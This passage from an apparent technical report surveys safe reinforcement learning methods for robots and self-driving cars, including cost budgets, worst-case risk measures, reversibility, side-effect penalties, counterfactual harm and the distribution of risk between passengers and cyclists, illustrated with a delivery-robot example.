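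The trade-off depends on the task. On later tasks where the only cost was for moving too fast, Ji and colleagues found that PPO-Lagrangian cut costs by 98 per cent and reward by 45 per cent. But a robot can always slow down, and finding a way through moving obstacles is much harder.

### Twenty-five unsafe steps in a thousand

Ray and colleagues set the limit of 25 without tying it to any real rate of injury, and it has become a convention. Ji and colleagues kept it in Safety-Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym. In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) used it for episodes of up to 1,000 steps, though they also tried limits of 0 and 15. Hazra and colleagues used 25 for navigation, for running robots and for a third set of tasks with different robots. In October 2026, Simsir and colleagues used it for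 all ten of their tasks.

A budget of 25 in 1,000 allows one unsafe step in every 40. That seems reasonable for a robot that clips the edge of a painted circle, but no city would accept it from a robot that hits pedestrians. Ray and colleagues write in their abstract that robots working with humans "should never cause injury" while exploring. The budget is a convenient setting for comparing algorithms, not a proposed limit for robots on the street. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their suite has not fully integrated safety constraints that concern people.

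In some of this research, the cost does not measure harm to other people. In *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, Tangri and Calliess (2026) test a simulated four-legged robot whose cost is the battery power it uses. Their example of safety in robotics is avoiding actions that destroy the machine's components. In this report's terms, these are harms to the agent and its owner, yet the algorithm treats them exactly as it would treat harm to a bystander.

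Merging costs is still common, and *Web Agent Agentic Reinforcement Learning Decision Model Under Multi-Cost and Failure Risk* (2026) reports that most existing methods for constrained reinforcement learning use a single cost. Separating costs need not be difficult. Moghimi and Ávila Pires present their method with a single constraint for simplicity, but describe extending it to several as straightforward.

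They also train a policy that takes the budget as an input, so its operator can change the limit without retraining. Plotting return against budget shows how much extra reward each increase in the budget would bring, which they suggest can help in choosing a limit. That is sensible for battery power, but if the budget is for pedestrian strikes, the curve shows only what the owner would gain from a looser limit, and someone would have to compare that gain with the pedestrians' losses.

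### What an average hides

The average cost of an episode can stay within budget while the harm is very unevenly spread. Eckel and colleagues point out that an average treats rare severe events and frequent mild ones as equal. If a bruised shin costs 1 and a broken hip costs 100, a robot that bruises one shin a day has the same average cost as one that breaks a hip every hundred days. Safety Gym's costs leave out severity altogether, recording only whether a step was unsafe. In a small demonstration by Moghimi and Ávila Pires, a robot car trained under an average limit had a mean cost slightly below the budget, but it often went over and sometimes incurred more than twice the permitted cost. When they penalised only the cost above the budget, the excess almost disappeared and the return fell only slightly.

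An average also hides harm that falls repeatedly on one person. Suppose the robot's five strikes in 1,000 trials all hit the same newsagent, whose shop door opens onto the route it uses most. The total is the same as if it had struck five strangers once each. A CMDP adds up costs over steps and episodes, and the sum doesn't show who was hit. The firm could set a separate safety budget for the newsagent, but the robot would then have to recognise him, which raises privacy problems.

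A constrained Markov decision process defines which finished policies are acceptable, but Ray and colleagues note that it does not by itself provide a way to stay within the budget during training. They therefore recommend reporting the cost rate, which includes every unsafe step from the first episode onwards. Even this rate can make a long training run look safer than it was, because months of careful behaviour at the end bring down the average despite the damage done at the beginning.

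Ray and colleagues trained their simpler robots for 10 million steps, so even a robot that met the budget exactly throughout would have had 250,000 unsafe steps. They expect that standard methods without any memory of past experience will always have trouble here, because such methods "must continually experience unsafe events in order to learn about them".

Gao and colleagues identify one reason agents go over budget while learning. The agent's estimates of each action's future cost contain random errors. When it is over budget, it looks for the action with the lowest estimated cost, which is often one it has underestimated. Say three gaps in a crowd each have a true cost of 2, but the robot's estimates are 1.2, 2.1 and 2.7. It picks the first, and the error then feeds into its estimates for the situations that lead up to that gap. When Gao and colleagues compared the estimates of two existing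 methods with true averages over 1,000 episodes, the estimates were consistently too low.

Gao and colleagues' remedy is to keep a memory of situations in which the agent has incurred a cost and add an extra cost to any situation that resembles one of them. In simulated running tasks with a speed limit, the agent stayed within its budget throughout training, and in navigation tasks it exceeded its budget by much less than the methods they compared it with. However, an agent that fills the memory from its own experience learns which situations are dangerous by causing harm in them. Gao and colleagues suggest building the memory from existing data in fields such as driving, where collecting unsafe examples is too expensive. A delivery firm could likewise use records of earlier robots' accidents, so its newest robot would not have to hit anyone to fill the memory.

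### Limits on the worst cases

Several alternatives limit bad episodes rather than the average. To see how they differ, suppose three robots each work for 100 days, and a bruise counts as one point of harm and a serious injury as up to 100.

| Harm over 100 days | Average per day | Days above 10 points | Average of the worst 1% of days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point every day | 1 | 0% | 1 |
| 50 points on two days | 1 | 2% | 50 |
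| 100 points on one day | 1 | 1% | 100 |

An average budget of one point a day would allow all three. A chance constraint limits how often the total cost C of an episode may exceed some level ℓ:

P(C > ℓ) ≤ ε

With ℓ at 10 points and ε at 2 per cent, all three robots pass again. The one that seriously injures somebody even looks better than the one with two moderately bad days, because a chance constraint doesn't measure how far harm exceeds the limit.

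Conditional value at risk (CVaR) does take this into account. It is the average cost of the worst fraction ε of episodes, which Tangri and Calliess write as

CVaR = the minimum over η of [η + (1/ε) × average of max(C − η, 0)]

where η is now a trial cut-off between ordinary and bad episodes. At ε = 1 per cent, this gives the last column of the table, and a limit of 10 would rule out the second and third robots. CVaR is also the stricter of the two measures. As Tangri and Calliess explain, any policy that keeps CVaR below ℓ also satisfies the chance constraint with the same ℓ and ε.

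Both are hard to estimate when the bad events are rare, because only the bad episodes carry information. In 1,000 episodes, the worst 2 per cent are 20 episodes, and an event that happens once in 10,000 episodes may not appear. Tangri and Calliess show that the relative error of both estimates grows without bound as the permitted probability shrinks.

They propose using the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the cost over all episodes instead. A result called Cantelli's inequality gives the highest possible probability of exceeding a limit for any distribution with that mean and spread. For a 2 per cent chance, it requires the mean to be at least seven standard deviations below the limit:

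ℓ − μ ≥ σ × √(1/0.02 − 1) = 7σ

This is very cautious, but assuming a bell curve would be unsafe. In two of the tasks, that assumption understated the true frequency of violations by factors of about 30,000 and two million.

In the navigation task, the new method exceeded its limit in an average of 1.1 per cent of episodes and a CVaR method in 1.5 per cent, both within the permitted 2 per cent. With each method, though, about one training run in eight missed that target. Both methods also earned far less reward, averaging 4.0 and 6.4 points respectively, against 69 for an agent that ignored the limit.

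The new method's estimates are stable only if many more than 2 per cent of episodes incur a cost. Battery use meets this condition, but pedestrian strikes should be too rare to do so. An engineer might merge strikes with more frequent events to get a steadier signal, but pedestrians would then lose their separate budget. Counting near misses with pedestrians in the pedestrian budget would give more data without combining harm to different parties.

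Another approach, which Ray and colleagues list among the possible constraints, is to limit the expected cost in each situation separately, requiring E[c(s, a)] ≤ d for every situation s. Hundreds of quiet streets could then no longer offset one dangerous doorway, so this limit would protect the newsagent better than any of the measures above. But it applies to the doorway rather than to him, so it protects him only while he is there. It also requires a good estimate of the danger in every situation, including those the robot has not yet tried.

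Eckel and colleagues measure how long unsafe behaviour lasts. For each episode, they divide the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps by the episode's length. They then take the largest such fraction from each batch of episodes and average these maxima over a stage of training. In one of their illustrations, two paths have similar total costs, but one spends eight steps in a row in the forbidden zone and the other at most three.

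They applied the measure to CPO and to WCSAC, a method that uses CVaR, on a task with a cost limit of 5. Both had a cost rate of 0.11 over training. In the worst batches from the last third of training, CPO's longest violations took up 0.20 of an episode and WCSAC's took up 0.50. But WCSAC's finished policies had an average cost of 0.01, while CPO's averaged 8.28, above the limit. A buyer who looked only at the finished policies would choose WCSAC without knowing how long its violations had lasted during training.

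How much the measure helps a bystander depends on the kind of harm. A robot that leans on someone's leg for eight steps scores worse than one that knocks a person down in one step. One algorithm scored well late in training because it had learned a short route straight through the forbidden zone, though Eckel and colleagues note that its total cost revealed this. The measure also cannot distinguish eight steps of contact with one person from bumping into eight people one after another.

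### Who decides what to count

Ray and colleagues give two main reasons for preferring constraints to penalties. First, a designer who wants a certain level of safety cannot work out the right penalty before training. Second, even a penalty that eventually produces a safe policy does not account for the need to be safe throughout training. The first reason is strong, and constraints also help outsiders. A city official can compare a limit of one pedestrian strike per 1,000 trips with the robot's accident records but can do little with a penalty of 90 points. Safety throughout training is mostly still a goal, because agents often exceed their budgets while learning.

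Ray and colleagues also discuss the main criticism of their approach, which is that a constraint depends on its cost function, and a person has to write that function just as they would a reward. If the designer forgets a kind of harm, the budget for it is in effect unlimited. On this view, constraints move the problem of specifying good behaviour elsewhere without solving it. A budget that counted only contact would leave out the man who jumped out of the robot's way and the passengers who fell inside the bus in Tallinn.

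They answer that designers need not write the costs by hand. The techniques that learn a reward from people's judgements can also learn a cost, and they conjecture that keeping the "don'ts" apart from the "dos" makes them easier to learn and to reuse on other tasks. This could fill some of the gaps, but the learned cost would depend heavily on whose judgements the designer collects. The firm's own engineers would probably mark a collision as unsafe. They might not think to mark a robot that passes close behind a blind man without touching him, and the firm would be unlikely to ask him.

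## Methods for avoiding irreversible harm

Several families of methods try to keep an agent from causing harm that nobody can undo. Under a safety budget, a careful week can make up for a bad one, but if the delivery robot knocks a cyclist off her bike and she never regains full use of her hand, later caution can't reverse the injury.

Whether a harm can be undone depends partly on who suffers it. A crushed motor may disable a robot permanently, but the firm can replace the robot by the next morning. If a robot hits a cyclist, her injury may be permanent even when the robot is barely scratched.

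### Keeping a way back

The performance guarantees of most exploration algorithms assume that every mistake is recoverable. This assumption, called ergodicity, means that from any state, some policy will take the agent to any other state. A state is the model's description of the agent's situation. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) point out in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* that physical systems rarely satisfy this assumption, since a helicopter, for example, cannot recover from a crash by itself. A novice pilot of a model helicopter avoids this risk by keeping it so close to the ground that it would land safely if switched off.

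Their method imitates this caution. The agent has a home state and a safety level δ (delta), and somebody may recall it at an unpredictable moment. A policy is δ-safe if there is a return policy such that

P(the agent gets home after the recall) ≥ δ

The probability covers both bad luck and the agent's uncertainty about its surroundings. An agent that knows a way back exists may still get stuck if the way home is to the left in one possible world and to the right in another, and it cannot tell which world it is in. Checking exactly whether a δ-safe policy exists can take an impractical amount of computing, so Moldovan and Abbeel use a stricter condition that is quicker to check.

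They tested the method on a simulated rover exploring two square kilometres of real Martian terrain. The rover could drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5, so it could easily enter a crater and never get out. Without the safety rule, it promptly did so. The rover was scored on how much uncertainty about the terrain it removed. It scored 3,214 without the rule, 7,680 with δ at 0.98, and 35,975 with δ at 0.70. A space agency might well accept a 30 per cent chance of stranding its rover to gain nearly five times as much knowledge as it would with δ at 0.98, because the agency owns the rover and gets the knowledge.

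In that test, the rover's state was the square of terrain it stood on. If the delivery robot used the same kind of model, it could hit a cyclist, drive back to its depot and still be able to reach every place on its map. Its policy would pass with δ at 1, a level that no exploring rover could meet on Mars. A cracked axle that stranded the robot a hundred metres from the depot would count as a failure, so with this model the rule protects the owner from losing a machine.

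The designer could add the cyclist's condition to the state. After injuring her, the robot could never return to a home state in which she was unhurt, so the rule would exclude the manoeuvre that injured her. But it would also exclude good changes that nobody can reverse. If the robot delivers antibiotics and they cure a patient, no return policy can bring back the state in which the pills are in the depot and the patient is ill. So the designer has to choose which changes the robot must be able to undo, and that requires judging which changes are bad.

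Moldovan and Abbeel's framework leaves room for that judgement because it can also limit the probability of leaving a predefined set of safe states and actions, and each limit can have its own level. A firm could accept a 10 per cent risk of stranding the robot while setting a far stricter limit on entering a crowded doorway. A later algorithm, in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016), combines both ideas by visiting only states that it predicts will meet a safety threshold and from which it can return to states it already considered safe. If the threshold were based on distance from people, it would protect bystanders more than the requirement to be able to return does.

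### Agents that try everything

An agent that insists on learning everything may be unable to avoid disaster at all. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove a result of this kind about agents that are "asymptotically optimal". Such an agent comes with a guarantee that, in any environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, it will eventually do as well as anything could from its current position. (An agent at the bottom of a pit can meet this standard if there is no way out.)

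The proof needs one assumption about the real environment, called "No Heaven", which is that no course of action leads to near-maximal reward forever. Any given event then has probability 1 of either happening or becoming inaccessible, meaning that the agent stops getting recognisable opportunities to cause it with more than a negligible chance.

The argument runs as follows. Suppose the agent has tried some manoeuvre only a few times, although chances to try it keep coming. There is a possible environment that matches everything the agent has seen so far but pays maximal reward forever after one more attempt. An agent guaranteed to become optimal in every environment cannot ignore that possibility indefinitely, so it tries again, and keeps trying without end. If each attempt has at least a probability ε (epsilon) of causing the event, the chance that it has still not happened after n attempts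 is at most

(1 − ε)^n

which shrinks towards zero. With a 1 per cent chance per attempt, 500 attempts leave less than a 1 per cent chance of having escaped it.

Cohen and colleagues concentrate on the agent's own destruction, and call an agent "incapacitated" if it can no longer destroy itself. But the theorem holds for any event, so a robot that remains able to push a cyclist under a lorry will eventually do so. The cyclist is safe only if the robot loses the opportunity, perhaps because it breaks down or somebody fences it in. An outcome that counts as ruin for the agent could therefore protect bystanders.

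The result gives no timetable and applies only where the world never resets. It also depends on a guarantee that the agent will become optimal in every computable environment. No working delivery robot has that guarantee, and a designer can give it up. Cohen and colleagues discuss an idealised agent that may stop exploring once the likely gain no longer justifies the risk, and they consider this reasonable. But that agent would still weigh gains and risks to its own reward, so it could stop too late to protect a bystander whose injuries the reward leaves out.

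One proposed agent, Mentee, leaves exploration to a mentor, who may be human. When Mentee expects to learn a lot, it is more likely to let the mentor choose the action. The probability that it defers to the mentor falls to zero over time, and its performance eventually at least matches the mentor's. Letting the mentor act has an advantage over giving the mentor a veto, since people often avoid a dangerous sequence of actions just because it is complicated and unfamiliar, and might not recognise the danger if the agent proposed it.

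Mentee's exploration is only as safe as its mentor. A mentor courier who never rides into a lamp post but regularly brushes past pedestrians would keep the robot's wheels safe while putting pedestrians at risk.

### When stopping is the safe choice

In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2026) study an agent that has to decide alone when to do nothing, since a mentor may be unavailable or too expensive. Their model is a contextual bandit, so no choice affects the next situation. The agent sees an input, such as a description of the street ahead, and either commits to a policy it already has or abstains. Abstaining always earns 0, while committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount.

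The agent can rely on its policy working on familiar inputs and on similar inputs having similar results, because the reward can change by at most L for each unit of distance between inputs. Suppose L is 2 and committing earns 0.5 in a familiar street. Committing must then earn at least 0.3 in a street 0.1 units away, but it could lose 5.5 in a street 3 units away.

Liaw and Plaut prove that if very unfamiliar inputs are common enough, an algorithm that always commits on its first turn can have an infinite expected loss compared with the best choices. They also prove that no algorithm can do well if every input is extremely unfamiliar, because the agent can't find out whether committing is worthwhile without risking catastrophe. Their algorithm therefore abstains outside a trusted region around the familiar inputs and commits within it unless the evidence already shows that committing is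 harmful. For inputs drawn from a fixed distribution, its average loss per decision, compared with the best choices, shrinks to zero over time, but this guarantee weakens rapidly as the number of features describing each input grows.

The guarantee depends on abstaining being harmless. For a robot, the natural way to abstain is to stop. Suppose a delivery robot is halfway across a narrow street when an ambulance approaches with its lights flashing. The algorithm makes the robot stop because the scene is unlike its usual deliveries, and the ambulance can't get past. The robot records a reward of 0 even though the patient has to wait. Emergencies are unusual almost by definition, so a robot that stops in unfamiliar situations will probably stop in some where stopping is dangerous.

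Giving the stop a negative reward would describe the situation better, but then the proofs would no longer apply. If either moving or stopping could be disastrous, and the robot didn't know which, it would face something close to what Liaw and Plaut call the "Heaven or Hell problem", where one of two untried actions is wonderful, the other is terrible, and the agent can only guess.

In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) criticise an earlier method for relying on an emergency stop that can effectively "stop time" in any state. Their algorithm, SOOPER, uses a more flexible fallback, a whole policy called a policy prior, which engineers obtain from existing data or a simulator. The prior should be cautious but need not be very good at the task. For a delivery robot, falling back might mean clearing the crossing at walking pace and waiting beside a wall.

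Before each move, SOOPER adds the cost the robot has already incurred to a pessimistic forecast of the cost still to come if it makes the move and then follows the prior. Where the robot's model of the world is uncertain, the forecast is higher. The robot makes the move only if the sum is below its safety budget. With a budget of 5 and a cost so far of 2, a forecast of 2.4 would let it go ahead and a forecast of 3.5 would hand control to the prior. (The forecast gives less weight to costs further in the future.)

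The robot also practises inside its learned world model. A practice run ends when the prior would have taken over, and the robot receives a cautious estimate of the reward the prior would have earned. This encourages it to find policies that beat the prior without using up the budget. Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the robot stays within its expected cost limit in every episode of learning, which is an advance on methods that meet the budget only at the end of training. They tested the method in simulation and on real hardware.

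But the proof assumes that the prior is already safe, meaning that its expected cost is within the budget. If the cost counts only collisions, a prior that parks across a hospital entrance has a cost of zero. Before trusting the fallback, the firm would have to include obstruction in the cost and test the prior on scenes such as an approaching ambulance, a wheelchair ramp or a fire exit.

### Penalties for changing the world

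Side-effect penalties charge the agent for altering its surroundings. The usual form, as Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, summarise it, is

reward − β × d(actual state, baseline state)

where d measures how far the two states differ and β (beta) sets the weight of the penalty. One measure, relative reachability, looks at how many states the agent can no longer reach, or can reach less easily, than it could from the baseline. Another, attainable utility preservation, looks at changes in the agent's ability to pursue a set of other goals. Both start from the agent's own abilities. They can register a cyclist's broken leg if her health is part of the state, but they don't measure what she has lost.

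The baseline decides which changes the robot pays for. Researchers have tried the state at the start, the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing since the start, and the state that would have resulted if it had done nothing in the latest step. Applied to the delivery robot, they work out like this:

| Event | Starting state | Inaction since the start | Inaction in the latest step |
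|---|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian walks home | Penalty | No penalty | No penalty |
| The robot knocks a cyclist down | Penalty | Penalty | Penalty |
| The robot leaves her on the ground without calling for help | Penalty continues | Penalty continues | No further penalty |

If the baseline is the starting state, the robot has a reason to stop pedestrians from going home. A baseline taken from the latest step gives it no reason to help the cyclist, because by then she would be on the ground whatever the robot did next. A baseline of inaction since the start gives the most sensible answers here, but it requires predicting how the whole street would have developed without the robot.

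*Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) argues that a penalty on reachability may also punish good side effects, because it doesn't account for what people want. In its method, the agent learns from feedback which effects are bad, but the task takes priority. The designer sets a "slack", the most task reward the agent may give up to reduce side effects. If the best policy delivers 40 parcels a day and the slack is two, the robot can reduce side effects only if it still delivers at least 38. This is nearly the reverse of a safety budget, which puts the limit on harm before the task.

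The priority is defensible for the intended cases, which exclude catastrophic effects. In the example given, a robot dirties a rug by pushing a box across it. The size of the penalty depends on the user's tolerance, and a user may prefer a dirty rug to a long wait. But if the rug belongs to a neighbour, the penalty should not depend on the user's tolerance.

Alamdari and colleagues measure the effect on others directly. Their agent's ordinary reward is multiplied by a "caring coefficient", α₁. When it finishes, it also receives

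α₂ × the average of V(final state)

where V is the total reward another agent can expect from then on, and the average covers different possible agents and goals. (They also discount this term slightly for delay.) A bruise might lower a pedestrian's V for a week and a spinal injury for the rest of his life, so a lasting harm counts for more than a passing one, and for the person who suffers it. The ratio of the two coefficients is a harm weight that anyone can read.

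In one experiment, two agents shared a small grid world with only one key, and each needed it to build a box. The learning agent could leave with the key or lose one extra point by putting it back. The table shows the result with α₁ set to 1.

| Weight on the other agent (α₂) | Learning agent | Other agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.011 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between about 0.011 and 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
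| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

The learning agent lost 1 point by returning the key and saved the other agent 90, so it returned the key if it gave the other agent a weight above 1/90. If the weight was above 1, it also let the other agent go first, giving up 8 points so that the other could gain 8. Much of the benefit therefore came from giving the other agent even a small weight. This is encouraging for cases in which an agent loses little by being considerate, such as when a robot could wait two seconds for someone to leave a shop.

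An agent that cares about one person can still make things worse for another. In a second example, an agent's shortest route crosses someone's garden. If the agent gives the gardener a weight of 0, it walks across the garden, and with a weight of 1 it goes around. With a weight of 10, it gives up 50 points to build a fence, which forces a third agent to take the long way too.

Alamdari and colleagues offer two alternatives to the average. The first uses the prospects of whoever would be worst off. The second replaces each V(final state) with the smaller of V(final state) and V(starting state), so the agent loses reward for making someone worse off but gains nothing for making someone better off. In their illustration, the agent decides where to leave a doll that several others want to play with. With the average, the agent leaves the doll close to most of them. With the first alternative,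 it reduces the distance for whoever is furthest away. With the second, it leaves the doll where it was, because moving it would hurt one agent. The second alternative seems best suited to bystanders because one pedestrian's gain cannot cancel another's injury, although the robot's own reward still can if the weight on others is low.

The agent needs at least a rough estimate of what other people value, and Alamdari and colleagues leave open how it would get one. They also acknowledge that people's rewards may be on different scales, and that an agent penalized for harm only when it finishes may have an incentive never to finish.

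A bystander can also lose something without being hurt. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) measure a person's "empowerment", which is how strongly their next few actions affect what happens to them. Formally, it is the mutual information between those actions and the resulting state. Suppose a robot regularly parks on a dropped kerb, and a wheelchair user gets past only when a stranger lifts her over. A measure of which states remain reachable may record no loss, because she can still reach the far side, but whether she gets there no longer depends on what she does.

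Yang and colleagues trained assistants to help one user in 400 small grid worlds that also contained a bystander. Depending on the assistant's abilities and training goal, the bystander ended up with less empowerment than under a randomly acting assistant in 27 to 96 per cent of layouts. Both extremes came from assistants that could freeze the bystander for three steps. The figure was 96 per cent when the assistant was trained to infer the user's goal and act on it, perhaps because the bystander's movements got in the way, and 27 per cent when it was trained to increase the user's empowerment.

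In some layouts, the bystander started out trapped in a corner behind a box, and the assistant learned to leave the box there. This counted as disempowering the bystander because the baseline was a random assistant, which would sometimes have moved the box by accident. It would not have counted as disempowering him if the baseline had been an assistant that did nothing.

Yang and colleagues also trained assistants on the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent and made no significant difference in the rest. It significantly reduced the user's reward. Yang and colleagues gave both people equal weight and note that there is no "ground truth as to who to prioritize".

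### Harm compared with what would have happened

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, build the comparison into the definition of harm itself. An action harms a person if that person would have been better off had the agent taken some default action instead. For an action a with outcome y, a default action ā and a person's utility U (a number for how well things go for them), the harm is

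h = the average of max(0, U(ā, y*) − U(a, y))

where y* is the outcome the default would have produced in the same circumstances. The maximum means that a case in which the person gained cannot cancel a case in which they lost.

Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills 20 per cent. Both have a survival rate of 80 per cent, but treatment 1 kills nobody, while half of those killed by treatment 2 would have recovered without it. With no treatment as the default, the harm is 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2. An agent that maximises utility minus λ × h, where h is the harm and λ is above zero, therefore prefers treatment 1.

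A collision penalty cannot make this distinction, because it depends only on what happened. Richens and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, any objective of that kind will favour a needlessly harmful action after some change in the environment, even if the agent retrains. The theorem does not establish how often such a change would occur in practice.

The formula uses the utility of a single "user", so applying it to bystanders requires care about whether to combine people's utilities before calculating harm. Suppose a manoeuvre gets a customer's parcel there early, which raises the customer's utility by 5 points, but lowers a pedestrian's utility by 4. If the designer adds their utilities first, the total rises by 1 and the harm is zero. If the designer calculates harm separately for each person, the pedestrian's harm is 4.

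Vaskov, Schwarting and Baker (2024), in *Do No Harm*, apply the idea to reinforcement learning for vehicles. With an ordinary safety budget, a vehicle that starts where a crash is already unavoidable cannot meet the limit, so the penalty keeps rising and learning becomes unstable. Vaskov and colleagues instead choose a default policy, such as braking hard, and penalise the learner only for violations that it caused or made worse:

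harm = max(0, violation under the learned policy − violation under the default)

A default that stays safely within the limit counts as zero violation, so the learner need not be safer than safe.

Two cases show how this works. In both, the severity of a collision is half the square of the impact speed, and the robot can brake at 2 metres per second squared. In the first case, a cyclist falls 3 metres in front of a robot travelling at 4 metres per second. Even if the robot brakes at once, it hits her at 2 metres per second, a severity of 2. If the learned policy also brakes at once, the harm is 2 − 2 = 0. If it hesitates and hits her at 3 metres per second, the severity is 4.5 and the harm is 4.5 − 2 = 2.5.

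In the second case, the cyclist is waiting 10 metres ahead. The robot could stop in 4 metres, but it tries to squeeze past and hits her at 3 metres per second. The default would have avoided the collision, so all 4.5 points count as harm.

The first collision looks blameless only because of the default. Here is the same fall with other defaults:

| Default | Severity under the default | Harm if the robot hits her at 2 m/s | Harm if it hits her at 3 m/s |
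|---|---|---|---|
| Brake when she falls | 2 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Steer round her, if there is room | 0 | 2 | 4.5 |
| Brake several seconds earlier | 0 | 2 | 4.5 |
| Never leave the depot | 0 | 2 | 4.5 |
| Carry on at full speed | 8 | 0 | 0 |

Within each column, the cyclist's injury is the same in every row, but the robot's share of the blame ranges from none to all. A firm could make almost any policy look harmless by choosing a careless default.

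Vaskov and colleagues guard against part of this by repeating the comparison at every state the robot passes through. If the robot was going too fast beside a row of parked vans and braking a little earlier would have prevented the crash, the comparison at that earlier state can attribute the harm to the robot. A collision is fully excused only when braking could not have prevented it at any point in the run. In their parking task, 22 per cent of test runs began in positions from which the default could not avoid a violation.

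On a simulated track with uncertain grip, the best version of the learned policies caused harm in 2 per cent of runs, compared with 4 to 10 per cent for methods without a counterfactual comparison. In the parking task, which simulated a tractor-trailer, the figures were 11 per cent and 16 to 23 per cent. The researchers measured harm by the same definition they used in training, which favours their method, but the method also had the highest success rate on both tasks. The obstacles were walls and other fixed objects, and the researchers could check whether harm would have happened anyway by replaying each run with the same random disturbances, which is impossible with a cyclist on a real street.

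In the parking task, some crashes that counted as unavoidable were preventable because the default, hard braking, was too weak. The learned policy sometimes avoided collisions that hard braking would not have avoided. Vaskov and colleagues note that adding evasive steering to the default would make such cases rarer.

The ambulance is a problem here too. If braking is the default, a robot that brakes in front of an ambulance follows the default, so its harm is zero however long the patient waits. For a patient who never agreed to have robots on the street, the more natural comparison is with a street with no robot. That baseline would be little use for teaching the robot to drive, because it would count every collision involving the robot, including those no policy could have prevented once the robot had set out. It is better suited to deciding what the firm owes the people its robot has hurt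 or delayed.

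## Dividing risk between passengers and other road users

A self-driving car passing between a lorry and a cyclist has to choose how close to come to each. Moving towards the cyclist puts her at more risk, because a collision could injure her badly, while moving towards the lorry puts the car's passengers at more risk, because the lorry is much heavier than the car. Geisslinger (2024), in *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, uses this scene to show how a vehicle's position in its lane distributes risk, even on a journey without accidents. Unlike the passengers, who chose the ride, the cyclist is a bystander.

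A motion planner is the software that works out where a vehicle should go over the next few seconds. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) point out in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* that planners designed to minimise risk have mostly assessed it from the vehicle's perspective. A planner that calculates a separate risk for each road user can include the cyclist's, but its designer has to decide how to weigh her risk against the passengers'.

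### From candidate paths to predicted injuries

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022) describe such a planner in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*. It repeats four steps throughout a journey:

1. It samples many possible paths and calculates every road user's risk on each.
2. It sorts the paths into four levels of validity, partly by whether they exceed a maximum acceptable risk.
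3. It calculates a cost for each path in the best level available.
4. It follows the cheapest path for one time step, then starts again.

Each risk is a collision's probability, p, times its harm, H. To estimate p, a neural network predicts where each of the other road users is heading and how far they might stray from that course. Harm runs from 0 for no injury to 1 for the worst possible, and depends on how abruptly the collision would change a person's speed. For road user A in a collision with road user B,

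Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 × v_A × v_B × cos α)

H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁ × Δv − c_area))

where m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle between their directions of travel. Geisslinger and colleagues fitted the constants c₀, c₁ and c_area (which depends on the point of impact) to American crash records, separately for people in vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists.

Suppose a 1,500 kg car travelling at 10 metres per second hits a cyclist from behind. She is travelling at 5 metres per second, and she and her bicycle weigh 90 kg together. Her speed changes by about 4.7 metres per second and the car's by about 0.3, so the collision might break her leg but would barely jolt the car's passengers. The model excludes property damage and personal characteristics such as age and gender, and it does not rank death against a lifelong disability.

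Each road user's risk on a path is the highest value of p × H at any moment along it. When the planner checks the vehicle's own risk against the maximum, it also combines the possible collisions with different road users:

R = 1 − (1 − R₁) × (1 − R₂) × …

Three separate risks of 0.01 come to just under 0.03.

The maximum acceptable risk can stop the car from overtaking a group of cyclists when it could safely stay behind them. But the planner may exceed the maximum if it has no valid path, and it then chooses a path based on risk alone, without weighing comfort or travel time. Geisslinger and colleagues do not propose a value for the maximum, but they compare it to an urban speed limit, which also implies a judgement about how much danger is acceptable in exchange for getting around.

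### Three paths past a cyclist

Among valid paths, the planner adds the cost of risk to the costs of discomfort and delay. The risk cost is

J_Risk = w_B × J_B + w_E × J_E + w_M × J_M − w_B × J_R

where each w is a weight and, for n road users,

J_B = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_n) / n

J_E = the average difference in risk between two road users, over all pairs

J_M = (the largest H)^γ, with γ at least 1

J_R = the sum of r_i × R_i, with each r_i at least 0 and below 1

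J_B favours the lowest total risk, J_E favours equal risks, J_M protects whoever could suffer the worst injury, and J_R discounts the risk of people who are responsible for the danger. (The preprint prints J_B instead of J_R in the last term of the risk cost. The first and last terms would then cancel and total risk would drop out, but the accompanying text makes clear that J_R is meant.)

The principles can recommend different paths. Suppose a car with one passenger can pass a cyclist in three ways:

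| Path | Passenger's risk | Cyclist's risk | Total | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.010 | 0.008 |
| B | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.009 | 0.001 |
| C | 0.0055 | 0.0055 | 0.011 | 0 |

A planner that protects only the passenger picks A, and one that minimises total risk picks B. One that requires equal risk picks C, although C is worse than B for both people, a choice philosophers call "levelling down".

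Mixing the principles doesn't necessarily solve the problem. If J_B and J_E have equal weights and the other terms are left out, J_B + J_E is 0.0055 for both B and C. For a path with a risk of 0.005 for each person, the sum would be only 0.005, so the planner would prefer it to both, even though it raises the passenger's risk by a quarter compared with B and doesn't reduce the cyclist's. In general, if w_E is more than half of w_B, these two terms reward the planner for increasing the risk of whoever is safest. A designer could prevent this by first discarding any path that is riskier than another for someone without being safer for anyone else.

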